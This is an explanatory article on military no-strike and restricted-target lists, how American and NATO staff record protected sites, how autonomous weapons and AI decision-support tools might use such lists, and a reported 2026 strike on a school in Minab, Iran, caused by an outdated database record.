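# No-strike and restricted-target lists in autonomous systems, and the misidentification of protected people, places and objects

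## What no-strike and restricted-target lists are, and how autonomous weapons use them

A no-strike list names places and objects that an armed force has put off limits to attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. Staff officers compile it when they plan a campaign, amend it during the fighting and check proposed attacks against it. A target list holds military targets that the staff has checked and accepted, or "validated". A restricted-target list holds validated targets that the force may attack only under certain conditions, such as without using a certain kind of bomb. Commercial targeting software already searches the no-strike list automatically. Participants in international talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one, have several times raised the idea that such weapons could recognise protected things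 and not attack them.

The law of armed conflict protects many more people, places and objects than any list contains. A list helps only those someone has recorded, and only if a person or program matches the record to the right thing on the ground. Misidentification means treating a protected person, place or object as a lawful target. It can result from a faulty record, match or classification.

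### The three lists

In American and NATO doctrine, a restricted target is a validated target that may be attacked only under certain conditions. People sometimes use "restricted-target list" loosely for anything a system must not attack, which is nearly the opposite. The 2018 edition of the American targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, places validated targets without restrictions on the joint target list and those with restrictions on the restricted target list. A restriction might forbid cluster munitions or require the attacker to coordinate with a particular national agency first. The manual gives the example of a group of remote mobile-phone towers that the adversary uses. The towers have no legal protection, but they are restricted because disabling them might also cut off the attacker's phones.

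The no-strike list contains things that international law or the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force) forbid attacking, and according to the manual it "is not a target list".

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) makes the same distinction but organizes the lists differently. NATO's restricted-target list is a subset of its joint target list, whereas the two American lists do not overlap. A program that treated every target on the joint target list as unrestricted would therefore be correct with American data but wrong with NATO data.

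NATO also allows a restriction to prohibit attack outright for operational, political or environmental reasons, so a restricted target and a hospital may both be off limits at the same time. The restricted target is still a valid military target, and its restriction must state how it limits the attack, how long it lasts and who may lift it. A hospital may be attacked only if it forfeits its protection. If a clerk entered a hospital on the restricted-target list by mistake, the next officer or program to read the entry would treat the hospital as a lawful target that could be attacked once someone approved it.

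NATO staff draw both targets and no-strike entities from an integrated database of every entity in the alliance's area of intelligence interest. They develop a candidate target by establishing what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. A validation board with a legal adviser accepts it on to the joint or restricted target list, and commanders choose from those lists what to attack in a given period. Just before the attack, the crew must obtain positive identification, which confirms that what they are about to hit is the target the commander approved. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes this sequence as repeated filtering of candidates, with no single moment of choice. A mistake in the shared database can therefore survive several filters, because each may start from the same faulty description.

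A site can be put on the no-strike list for policy reasons as well as legal ones. In a reservation to the previous edition of NATO's doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany insisted that because a listing may be based on policy, an attack on a listed entity does not always break the law. The 2021 edition carries similar wording in a footnote. For software, it matters more that an object's absence from the list does not make it a lawful target.

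### What the law protects, and when protection lapses

The lists rest on the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. As Sari notes, the law defines civilians and civilian objects negatively, as whatever does not qualify as military. No list of them could therefore be complete, and a no-strike list records only those that staff knew enough about and thought important enough to enter.

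Some objects have special protection in addition to their civilian status. For example, under the rules that NATO applies, a force may not direct hostilities against cultural property unless military necessity imperatively requires it, and should also respect the area immediately around the property.

Protection can lapse when an enemy puts a protected place to military use. NATO gives the examples of a church used only as a weapons store and an empty hospital that houses a command post. If the hospital still treats patients, it keeps its protected status under NATO's text and counts as "dual-use". The United States entered a reservation against that passage, holding that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that military use removes a hospital's protected status even while medical work continues. Otherwise, the United States argues, a force could shield a military objective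 by placing it together with a protected one. Even when a place has lost its protected status, the rule of proportionality still forbids an attack whose expected civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Two allied forces could therefore classify the same working hospital differently if it had a headquarters in its basement. A database field reading "protected: yes" is also less reliable than it looks, because it records somebody's judgement, on a certain date, about how people were using a building.

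### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Software uses these lists in two quite different kinds of machine. The first is the autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, gives a widely shared definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, shape, movement, weight or radio signals, and it applies force when the readings fit a target profile, the set of sensor conditions that it treats as a target.

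In a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons development, Richard Moyes explained that a person using an ordinary shell or bomb applies force to a "where and when", while a person using a profile-driven weapon applies it to a "what". The place and moment of the strike then depend on what the sensors meet. The crudest profile is that of the pressure-operated anti-personnel mine, which Moyes illustrates as "weight greater than 10kg". The threshold for an anti-vehicle mine might be 150 kg. The anti-personnel mine is intended for enemy soldiers, but a farmer, a cow and a car also fit its profile.

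Lawyers disagree over whether mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated ones. Sari excludes them because a mine reacts to whatever touches it and does not choose between alternatives. He uses the Harpy as his model of an autonomous weapon. It is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying weapon that can circle over an area while it looks for a target. After launch into a set area, the Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without human approval. According to the ICRC, current autonomous weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often with a supervisor who can intervene, though armed forces have begun to loosen those limits.

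A planner who aims a bomb at coordinates can check them against the no-strike list before release, but a weapon like the Harpy has no strike coordinates to check at launch. The ICRC concludes that the user must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. To help with that judgement, planners could use a no-strike list to draw a search area free of listed sites, or engineers could load the list into the weapon as a veto, a rule that blocks an attack on any listed or recognised protected entity regardless of other inputs.

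A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the use of force to people. Project Maven, an American programme, applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data before it flags a possible target. A person must therefore make at least one decision between the system's output and an attack, though Sari observes that in some cases the person may do little more than confirm.

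Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from the data company Palantir that draws a circle around a proposed target and searches data sets for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites inside it. The tool always searches the global no-strike list. The customer sets the radius, picks the other data sets and decides how many times the check runs during the targeting process. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir's engineers want to add newer material, such as phone locations and recent photographs from social media or aid groups, which a targeting officer can accept or reject. The officer may therefore catch an outdated entry, but in an autonomous weapon nobody would catch it unless a supervisor happened to notice in time.

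### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A no-strike list is a forbidden list, meaning a list of what a force must not attack. A target list is a permitted list of individual objects that the force may attack. A target profile is in effect a permitted list too, but it covers a type of object. A system that relied on a forbidden list alone would treat an object on neither list as open to attack, while one that relied on a permitted list would leave it alone.

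Suppose a weapon targets army trucks by the heat of their engines. The table shows the outcome for four objects in its search area under three designs.

| Object in the search area | Forbidden list alone | Permitted profile alone | Permitted profile plus veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| New clinic on no list, without truck-like heat | Attack | No attack | No attack |
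| Ambulance that the veto recognises | No attack | Attack | No attack |
| Ambulance that the veto fails to recognise | Attack | Attack | Attack |

No responsible force would field the first design in its pure form, because it fires at anything that hasn't been excluded. The permitted profile protects the clinic, and the veto also protects the recognised ambulance. Neither protects the ambulance in the last row. How often that case arises depends on the veto's miss rate, which is the share of protected entities that it fails to recognise as protected.

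Article 36 objects to giving weapons profiles of what they must not hit, and most of its argument would apply even if weapons recognised those things well. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A profile of protected objects singles out the few that sensors can detect, which shifts the burden on to civilians to make themselves detectable. (NATO's 2021 doctrine includes a presumption of civilian use in cases of doubt; the United States rejected it in another reservation.) The commander would also have to predict how these profiles interact with the target profiles. Most seriously, commanders who trusted the weapon to spare protected objects might send it into places where they would otherwise have held back, which would increase the number of attacks.

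The complaint about burdens applies fully to a forbidden list used alone, but less well to a veto added to a permitted profile. If the profile, area and duration stay the same, the veto can only prevent attacks. The dispute is over whether they would stay the same. Article 36 expects that militaries would change them, but it supports this forecast with reasoning and no field data. It proposes that operators assume the veto will not work when they estimate the civilian harm from an attack. The veto could then still save an ambulance, but nobody could cite it as a reason for attacking. Article 36 is less concerned about simple settings, such as a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

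Permitted lists also fail, usually because they are too coarse. If the truck-hunting weapon fires once at the first warm engine it meets, in an area with five army vehicles and fifteen civilian ones that it is equally likely to meet, it has a three in four chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Sari argues that the legal duty to verify targets applies to the particular object in front of the sensor. A staff may establish that mobile rocket launchers as a class are military objectives without establishing whether that object is a launcher or a lorry.

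Profiles suit objects that are military by nature, such as warships and air-defence radars, but work very badly for an ordinary house that has become a command post, because its status depends on what people do inside. The ICRC considers such cues too dependent on context for a generalised profile. In August 2026 it therefore recommended that governments limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. This would leave a very short list of permitted targets and rule out autonomous attacks on many lawful ones, including commandeered civilian lorries and occupied buildings. A person would have to select each of those targets.

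### Three routes to a mistaken attack

The simplest cause of a mistaken attack on a protected entity is a missing or wrong record. A clinic may have opened after the last update, or an old entry may still describe a building as a barracks after it has become a school. Better matching doesn't prevent these errors, because the program looks up the right building but the list's information about it is missing or wrong.

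In other cases the list is accurate, but the check fails to match the proposed target to its entry. A hospital may be on the list and still be missed because the aimpoint has a coordinate error, the search radius is too short, or the entry marks the main gate of a large compound and the bomb is meant for a building at the far end. NATO divides positive identification into function and location, and a crew can get one right and the other wrong. It may have the correct coordinates but be mistaken about what stands there, or correctly identify the enemy headquarters but hit the house next door.

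A list of fixed places cannot include the remaining protected people and objects. Ambulances, aid convoys and medics move, and a wounded soldier may have been a lawful target a minute earlier and become protected without moving. The ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons directed at people would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, and could violate the ban on giving "no quarter", that is, on leaving no survivors. Article 36 points out that keeping civilians out of the area does not remove this danger, because soldiers who are out of the fight remain inside it. Their protection depends on what a sensor or a human observer can make out at the moment of attack, or on a signal they manage to send.

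## Deciding what is protected and recording it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is probably the most detailed public account of how an armed force compiles a no-strike list. It is an instruction to the whole American military, numbered CJCSI 3160.01B. The Pentagon restricted it to official use and later released it under freedom-of-information law. It covers both keeping the list and estimating collateral damage, which is the harm an attack would do to people and buildings near the target. Both tasks draw on the same records.

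There are newer versions of the 2015 text. NATO cites version 01C of April 2018, version 01D is from May 2021, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites version 01E of July 2024. The Pentagon does not seem to have published 01D or 01E, so some details below may be out of date. The main arrangements are probably still in place, since they barely changed between the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) and the 2015 text. In both, the commander responsible for a region approves its list, a single coordinator should manage it, and the records are kept in one database.

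That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), holds potential targets as well as protected entities. A hospital and a barracks are therefore the same kind of record, and software tells them apart mainly by a code for what each place does. The Pentagon plans to eventually replace MIDB with a newer AI-powered system called MARS, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, but American planners were still using both in early 2026.

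### Nominating an entity

Almost anyone with useful knowledge can start the process. Military units, intelligence agencies and allies nominate places they know about. The instruction does not oblige the State Department or coalition partners to report where their people are working, but they should. The approved route is MIDB or a web portal, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commands to expect information by fax, phone, e-mail and personal visit too, and someone must then type that information in.

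A good nomination includes the date, the country, the entity's name, its coordinates and their accuracy, and an outline of its perimeter. It also includes the number of people who work there and their hours, if the nominator knows them. Commands should ask how long the occupants expect to stay, which matters for temporary sites such as a field clinic or a relief agency in rented offices.

Analysts record protected entities in order of priority because they can't record every clinic in a country at once. If the command already has a target list, they use it to decide where to look first. Without one, they can start from areas the command has marked out for searching or for special engagement rules. Failing that, they go region by region. Among towns, they start with the national capital, then move to regional capitals, then cities of more than 250,000 people, then those of more than 100,000,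 then those of more than 20,000, and leave everywhere else until last.

This order makes sense for planned strikes. It suits autonomous weapons less well, because they may find targets where analysts have done the least work. A command could reduce the problem by declaring the weapon's search area early enough for analysts to cover it. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff also cautioned commands that records for entire countries might be less detailed if those countries were outside the intelligence agencies' priorities, and told the commands to have procedures ready for filling the gaps in a crisis.

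### Function codes and categories

An analyst then characterises the entity, which mostly means deciding what it is for and giving it a five-digit function code. The codes for protected facilities fall into fourteen groups, with ten in Category I, the most sensitive, and four in Category II.

| Category | Group | What it covers | Sample codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | Diplomatic offices, foreign missions and other states' non-military property | Embassies 77810 |
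| I | 2 | Religious, cultural and historical institutions, cemeteries | Mosques 77612, museums 77621 |
| I | 3 | Property, equipment and personnel of intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations | Non-governmental organisations 77870 |
| I | 4 | Medical facilities, civilian and military | Hospitals 43410, clinics 43420 |
| I | 5 | Non-military schools, universities and day-care centres | Grammar and secondary schools 49610 |
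| I | 6 | Civilian refugee camps and concentrations | Refugee camps 75300 |
| I | 7 | Prisoner-of-war camps, prisons and government detention centres | Prisoner-of-war camps 75900 |
| I | 8 | Facilities whose destruction could release pollution or toxic chemicals | Nuclear power plants 42140 |
| I | 9 | Dams and dikes whose failure could flood civilian areas | Dams 43900 |
| I | 10 | Facilities that astronauts and crewed space flights depend on | Human space-flight support 84002 |
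| II | 11 | Civilian housing, including family housing on military property | Apartment complexes 49720 |
| II | 12 | Civilian meeting places such as stadiums, parks and theatres | Stadiums 46230 |
| II | 13 | Public utilities and services, including power, water, transport, police and banks | Fire stations 43600 |
| II | 14 | Processing and storage of food for civilians | Grain elevators 18212 |

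A command produces the first draft of a list by querying the MIDB database for every record in a country that carries one of a core set of codes. It then adds other kinds of site as its rules of engagement require. The core codes cover medical facilities, schools, religious and cultural sites, embassies, aid organisations, camps, prisons, dams, water supply, sewage works and nuclear power stations. The Secretary of Defense or the President can change the categories for a particular operation.

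Homes, hotels, shops and stadiums are not on the core list, but they are still civilian objects, and staff count them when estimating the damage around a target. A program that checked an aimpoint only against the core list would find no entry for an apartment block and would let the attack go ahead.

The descriptions and the codes also don't quite match. Group 8 covers industrial plants and storage depots that could release toxic chemicals, but its only assigned codes are for nuclear power stations, water treatment and sewage processing. A chemical works therefore belongs in the most sensitive category by description, but a search by code will miss it unless the command has added one. Police stations have the same problem in group 13. Software given only the code tables would not detect these gaps, though an experienced targeting officer probably would.

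Under one passage of the instruction, whether a Category I site appears on the list, and whether a Category II site keeps its protection, may depend partly on whether the military advantage of an attack outweighs the legal and policy concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the law, because a large advantage does not turn a working school into a military objective. The proportionality test weighs advantage against harm, but only after someone has established that the target is lawful. The wording makes more sense for sites that a command lists only as a matter of policy, and elsewhere the instruction ties loss of protection to military use.

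### What a record contains

A no-strike list must give at least eight things for each entry, where they apply:

- the country code
- an identification number, usually a Basic Encyclopedia or BE number
- a suffix that distinguishes entries sharing that number
- the record's status
- the function code
- the name
- the coordinates, or a virtual location such as an internet address
- the method by which someone derived the coordinates

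The method matters because the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out some kinds of imagery as too inaccurate for automated damage estimates. They also require protected sites to be located as accurately as targets.

A single coordinate is a poor description of a large site. Suppose a hospital compound measures 300 metres by 200 and its record holds only the centre point, which is about 180 metres from each corner. A check for entries within 100 metres of the aimpoint would miss the hospital if the aimpoint were a ward near one corner. Widening the check to 180 metres would cover the whole compound but also about 42,000 square metres of surrounding land, so the software would raise alarms about targets well outside the hospital grounds. If the record holds an outline instead, the software can test whether the aimpoint falls inside the compound and measure the distance to its boundary.

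In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described a stored outline of each facility as the ideal. By 2015 they required analysts to record each facility's centre and corner points. They also told commands to encourage nominators to send a full outline, partly because automated tools work better with one.

The list's minimum fields do not include the outline, the date when someone last confirmed the entry, or the expected length of occupancy, although nominators may have supplied both a date and an estimate. If a command exported only the minimum fields, the receiving software would get a set of points, with no dates to distinguish a hospital that an analyst checked last week from one that nobody has checked in ten years. Anyone loading such a list into a weapon would want to ask for the fuller record.

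### Checking the entry

Each nomination goes to the office responsible for that kind of record, which must confirm the function code before it approves the entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, supervises these offices. The agency and the regional command both look for errors, and the instruction names four kinds:

- **City-centre coordinates.** A clerk who knows only which town a clinic is in may enter the middle of the town. The clinic is then on the list, but the entry protects the wrong spot.
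- **Several numbers or names for one entity.** An analyst may correct one copy of the record and leave the other unchanged.
- **A number that belongs to one entity and a name that belongs to another.** A search by number and a search by name then give different answers.
- **A wrong function code or suffix.** If an analyst codes a school as a barracks, a query for schools will not return it, and it never reaches the draft list.

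Software could catch many cases of the first three by looking for clusters of records at town centres, near-duplicates and mismatched fields. A wrong function code is harder to find because the record may be internally consistent, so someone has to look at the building or already know it. All four are mistakes made when the record was created. An entry that was correct in 2012 but became wrong when the tenants changed would pass the software checks.

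Commands must also make sure that nothing on the no-strike list is on the joint target list or the restricted target list. They repeat the comparison whenever any of the three lists changes. When a target is added at short notice, staff check it against the no-strike list before the attack. The comparison is good at finding an entity that two offices have listed differently. It finds nothing when a school is on the target list as a barracks and absent from the no-strike list, because no two entries conflict. It can also miss a building listed under two identification numbers, unless the software compares locations too.

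Adding an entity to the no-strike list requires less proof than adding one to a target list. A command may add an unverified entity at its own discretion, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff call this prudent when the entity is at risk. Staff must then identify and locate it as soon as possible. A mistaken entry may delay or prevent a lawful attack until someone corrects it, but leaving a hospital off the list may lead to an attack on it. If unverified entries pile up, however, officers who keep finding false ones may start to discount the rest.

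Analysts must treat a clinic or school on a military base as a separate facility, with its own boundary and function code, and must assume that it serves its protected purpose unless they can confirm otherwise. The school goes on the no-strike list even when the base around it goes on the target list. A commander may still attack the base, but must count likely harm to the school as collateral damage.

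The two entries may still share a BE number, leaving only the function code, the suffix and often the name to distinguish them. Software that matched on the number alone would treat the base and its school as the same object and, depending on how the rule was written, would either block every attack on the base or clear an attack on the school. The presumption also helps only once an analyst has recognised what the building is and the database reflects this. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that in 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at a supposed naval site in Minab, Iran, in a tool with no link to the targeting database, and that in February 2026 a missile hit what was by then a school.

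### Approval and distribution

Staff who might know of a mistake or an omission should review the list before the commander approves it. They include military lawyers, civil-affairs officers, coalition liaison officers and a group that brings in civilian agencies. Each command sets its own procedure for approving and updating the list.

Later reviews may cover only additions and deletions, on the grounds that staff have already verified everything on the original list. This saves a great deal of work, but an old entry can go years without being rechecked, even at a command that follows the procedure exactly. The instruction calls for "frequent and routine reviews" by the coordinator but sets no interval and doesn't require each review to cover every entry.

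MIDB is the main means of distributing the list. Allies and units without access to it receive copies by e-mail, web posting or military message. These copies can become outdated as soon as they arrive, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that delays in passing on changes increase the risk to civilians. Officers can also display the list as a map layer in their battle-management systems, alongside planned attacks. Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack. A weapon that carries a stored copy can check targets only against the list as it stood at the last update.

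The people who use the list get fairly little instruction in how it works. Analysts qualify in collateral damage estimation through a five-day course, in which the Joint Targeting School allots one hour to the no-strike process. The lesson on automated tools also lasts an hour, but it comes after the exams and is not tested. The course is for people who estimate damage, so the coordinators who maintain the lists may have other training.

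### How an entity loses protection

When a school loses its protection because fighters store weapons there, analysts keep its existing record, including the school code, and add a second record for the same building with a code for its military function, which the instruction calls a "hostile" code. Keeping both is useful because the fighters may leave and the building may become a school again.

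The new code gives the command the option of attacking, but before a planned strike, the regional commander or a designated representative must take the entity off the no-strike list and place it, with its hostile code, on the target list or the restricted target list. Staff record the date, the time and the reason. No lower level of command may make this change, and higher authorities may reserve it for themselves.

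As an exception, the force may attack the building without first putting it on a target list when intelligence confirms the military use and the attack cannot wait, or when troops are under fire from the building. Hospitals have an extra safeguard under the First Geneva Convention, which the instruction quotes in a footnote. Their protection may end only after a warning has gone unheeded, and the warning must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate.

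The table follows a school through the procedure.

| Situation | Codes in the database | On the no-strike list? | On a target list? | Is a planned attack permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary school | School | Yes | No | No |
| Analysts have added a hostile code | School and hostile | Yes | No | No |
| The commander has approved the change | School and hostile | No | Yes | Yes, if proportionate |
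| The commander has approved it as dual-use | School, with a written remark | No | Yes | Yes, if proportionate |
| A year has passed with no sign of a return to teaching | Hostile only | No | Yes | Yes, if proportionate |

The second and third rows have identical codes but opposite answers. A machine that read only the codes could not determine whether the commander had approved an attack. If its designers let the hostile code override the school code, it would clear the building for attack as soon as an analyst entered the hostile code. If they let the school code take precedence, it would block an attack that the commander had properly approved. Software that rebuilt the no-strike list each night by querying for school codes would also block that attack, because it would put the building back on the list.

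To handle such a record correctly, a machine would need the current no-strike and target lists as well as the codes. It would also need data showing whether the hostile code was still in effect, who had approved the change and when, and which part of the site the change covered. For a hospital, the data would also have to show whether anyone had given a warning and how long ago. The instruction requires staff to log the time and reason for a change of status, but it has no field for the warning. Even a complete record would not show whether the fighters were still there.

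Over time, the procedure also favours the hostile record over the protected one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews of any entity that has lost protection. If it shows no sign of returning to its old function after twelve months, commands should have the protected record removed, leaving only the target. There is no matching deadline for removing the hostile code. If the pupils returned in the fourteenth month, the database would list their school only as a military target. The responsible analysts are supposed to keep the removed entity under review, so someone may restore it, but only if the analysts notice that the pupils are back.

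### Dual-use entities

A dual-use entity serves both a military and a civilian purpose. Typical examples are power stations, fuel depots, telephone networks, media centres and factories. The 2015 instruction defines them as valid military targets, although the rules of engagement for a particular operation may still forbid attacking them. A building that enemy forces use only for military purposes is a target but not a dual-use entity.

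Commanders decide which of these a place is, and they are supposed to start from its "predominant function". The instruction gives no threshold, so two careful officers could disagree about the same site. Another paragraph refers to sites that can lose protection when they no longer serve a civilian purpose and fighters occupy them. This wording is close to the NATO text that the United States later rejected.

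Civilians inside a dual-use site keep their civilian status whatever the decision. Analysts must include those within the site's outline in the casualty estimate, which is another reason to have one. For large sites, the 2015 version added a method for calculating what percentage of the facility an attack would affect.

The database treats dual use differently from complete conversion to military use. An analyst records dual use as a remark, and the entity keeps its civilian function code, with no second code added, even on the target list. People can read the remark easily, but a program has to find it in free text, interpret the analyst's wording, and work out whether it still applies. If a program ignored remarks, a dual-use power station on the target list would appear to be a protected site listed for no reason.

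### People, networks and the age of the pictures

American doctrine recognises five types of entity, any of which can be protected: facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and virtual entities such as computer networks. The two sensitivity categories apply only to facilities, however, because nobody had set criteria for the other types by 2015. The description of Group 3, for example, includes the personnel and equipment of aid organisations, but an aid worker or a lorry has no sensitivity category.

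Automatic generation of the list is similarly limited to entities that have geographic coordinates in MIDB. Staff may enter individuals, accounts and networks by hand until procedures for them mature, or mention them in the remarks on a related building, so a hospital's computer network might appear as a sentence in the hospital's record. A network qualifies for protection if it supports a protected function such as medical care or water control, and nominators should supply an internet address and the location of any physical equipment. The 2015 procedure does not list comparable identifying details for medics and ambulances.

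The instruction's one apparently firm age limit is that, before an attack, commands should ensure that the imagery behind the damage estimate is no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander, or a formally designated representative, may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change among the civilian objects in the area. The 2009 version allowed the same extension without naming anyone who had to approve it. Both versions could allow an extension when intelligence shows no sign of change only because nobody has been watching the area.

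No-strike records can be more than six months old despite this limit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state in a footnote that the limit implies no "refresh" standard for the intelligence database, so an analyst could estimate damage from a photograph taken last week while the record describing the target was ten years old. The photograph might reveal an error in the record if, for example, it showed a playground and the analyst thought to question the target itself. But the purpose of the estimate is to find out what near the target might be harmed, and the analyst starts from a target that other people have already identified. Changes introduced in 2015 made this division of labour more explicit by specifying that positive identification is not primarily the damage analyst's job.

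### NATO practice

NATO spreads responsibility more widely. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, designates protected entities. SHAPE, its military headquarters in Europe, runs the process, and the commander of an operation normally owns that operation's list. The operation plan sets out how member states nominate entities and who may amend the list. A partner country that hosts an operation may have to supply its own list of protected places before it takes part in targeting. This gives NATO local knowledge, but the doctrine does not describe how staff should check it.

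Removing an entry from NATO's list can be harder than under the American procedure. If the Council or the supreme commander in Europe placed a site on the list, removing it requires whatever approval the supreme commander directs. The doctrine gives schools as an example, because most members have endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration, a 2015 political commitment to protect education in wartime. Both systems allow self-defence. A NATO force may respond to fire from a listed building without first changing the list, if it obeys the law of armed conflict.

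NATO's data are less independent of the United States than its procedures are. The integrated database behind its lists comes mainly from the American MIDB, so an American error can pass into the alliance's list, and agreement between the two would be weak evidence that an entry is right. SHAPE keeps its database "under constant review", with no stated interval. Analysts at a NATO site in Britain and at military schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands also learn damage estimation from the American course.

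Some terms, such as "dual-use", mean different things in different doctrines. In NATO's doctrine, a dual-use facility may or may not be a valid military objective, and someone has to decide case by case. Germany objected that dual-use facilities are valid objectives by definition, which is also how the American instruction defines them. If someone copied an American analyst's "dual-use" remark unchanged into a NATO record, an American reader would take the facility to be a valid military objective, while a reader following NATO's text would think that still had to be decided.

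## Keeping the list complete and current

A record becomes outdated when the site changes. Clinics move, armies give up land and schools open in former barracks, but the database entry stays the same until an analyst updates it.

This is how an American missile came to hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign. It was the deadliest American targeting error of this century by number of children killed, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by mid-October 2026 and does not appear to have done so since. Most of the public account therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post, and parts of it may be wrong.

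### The school in Minab

Satellite images from 2013 show the building that became the school in the same compound as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), later images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2015, separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, the school had three public entrances, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. The school also had its own website, according to the title of Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

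The analyst whose 2019 remark never reached the American targeting database reportedly told one other person about the change. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years and that nobody corrected the database.

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is part of the naval compound | Military facility |
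| 2015–2016 | Walls and separate entrances appear | No change |
| 2017 | A play area is visible | No change |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst's remark goes into an unlinked tool |
| 2022 | New walls separate a clinic from the other buildings | Still a military facility, despite further reviews |
| February 2026 | The school is open | Central Command takes coordinates from the old record |

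The targeting staff were using pictures that nobody had updated for seven years, according to New York Times reporting cited by the Los Angeles Times. The pictures would then date from about 2019, when the walls, entrances and play area were already there, so their age can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked at them closely, or people who already believed the label saw nothing that made them doubt it.

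袁 (2026), summarising CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, mentions a newer satellite image, from December 2025, that shows many people playing in the school yard. The image would have been recent enough to meet the 90-day limit on imagery for damage estimates.

It is still unclear exactly what the record listed. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding marked the building as a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. One of The Washington Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but could not say whether the military had confused the two.

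Responsibility for the record is also unclear. Every target in the database has an agency that is supposed to keep it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that responsibility for this one probably fell to either Central Command's own intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had historically given Iran's navy less priority than Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

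### The first day of the war

Both of the Pentagon's target databases had warnings that records on Iran needed checking before use. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, which two of CNN's sources attributed to "expediency". Aydogan (2026), citing the same CNN investigation, reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had been updating records in the weeks before the war, but began with mobile and more threatening targets and left many fixed sites for later. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old.

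American doctrine also allows a commander to order an extra round of target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this round before the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command used this optional process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

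American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the assault as nearly double the scale of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. The provincial governor said the strike on the school came at about 10:45 in the morning, but a father waiting outside for his two sons, who both died, told The Washington Post that he had arrived at about 11:20, before the first explosion. Teachers were calling parents to take their children home.

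Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says three missiles hit the compound and puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* found that a clinic and other nearby buildings were also hit.

People had approved the target and its coordinates in advance, so this was not an autonomous weapon choosing its own target. The missiles seem to have gone where the planners sent them, so more accurate missiles would have made no difference.

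### Casualties and inquiries

In early March, Al Jazeera (2026) published the first toll that Iranian authorities presented as final, along with a count of at least 95 wounded. Later figures vary, partly because Iranian state media have used more than one. The November figure in the table comes from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, as reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

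| Whose figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | 165 | Most were girls aged 7 to 12 |
| Iranian state media, March | At least 175 | Many |
| Iranian state media, by July | At least 182 | 168 |
| Press TV, November | 168 | 123 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
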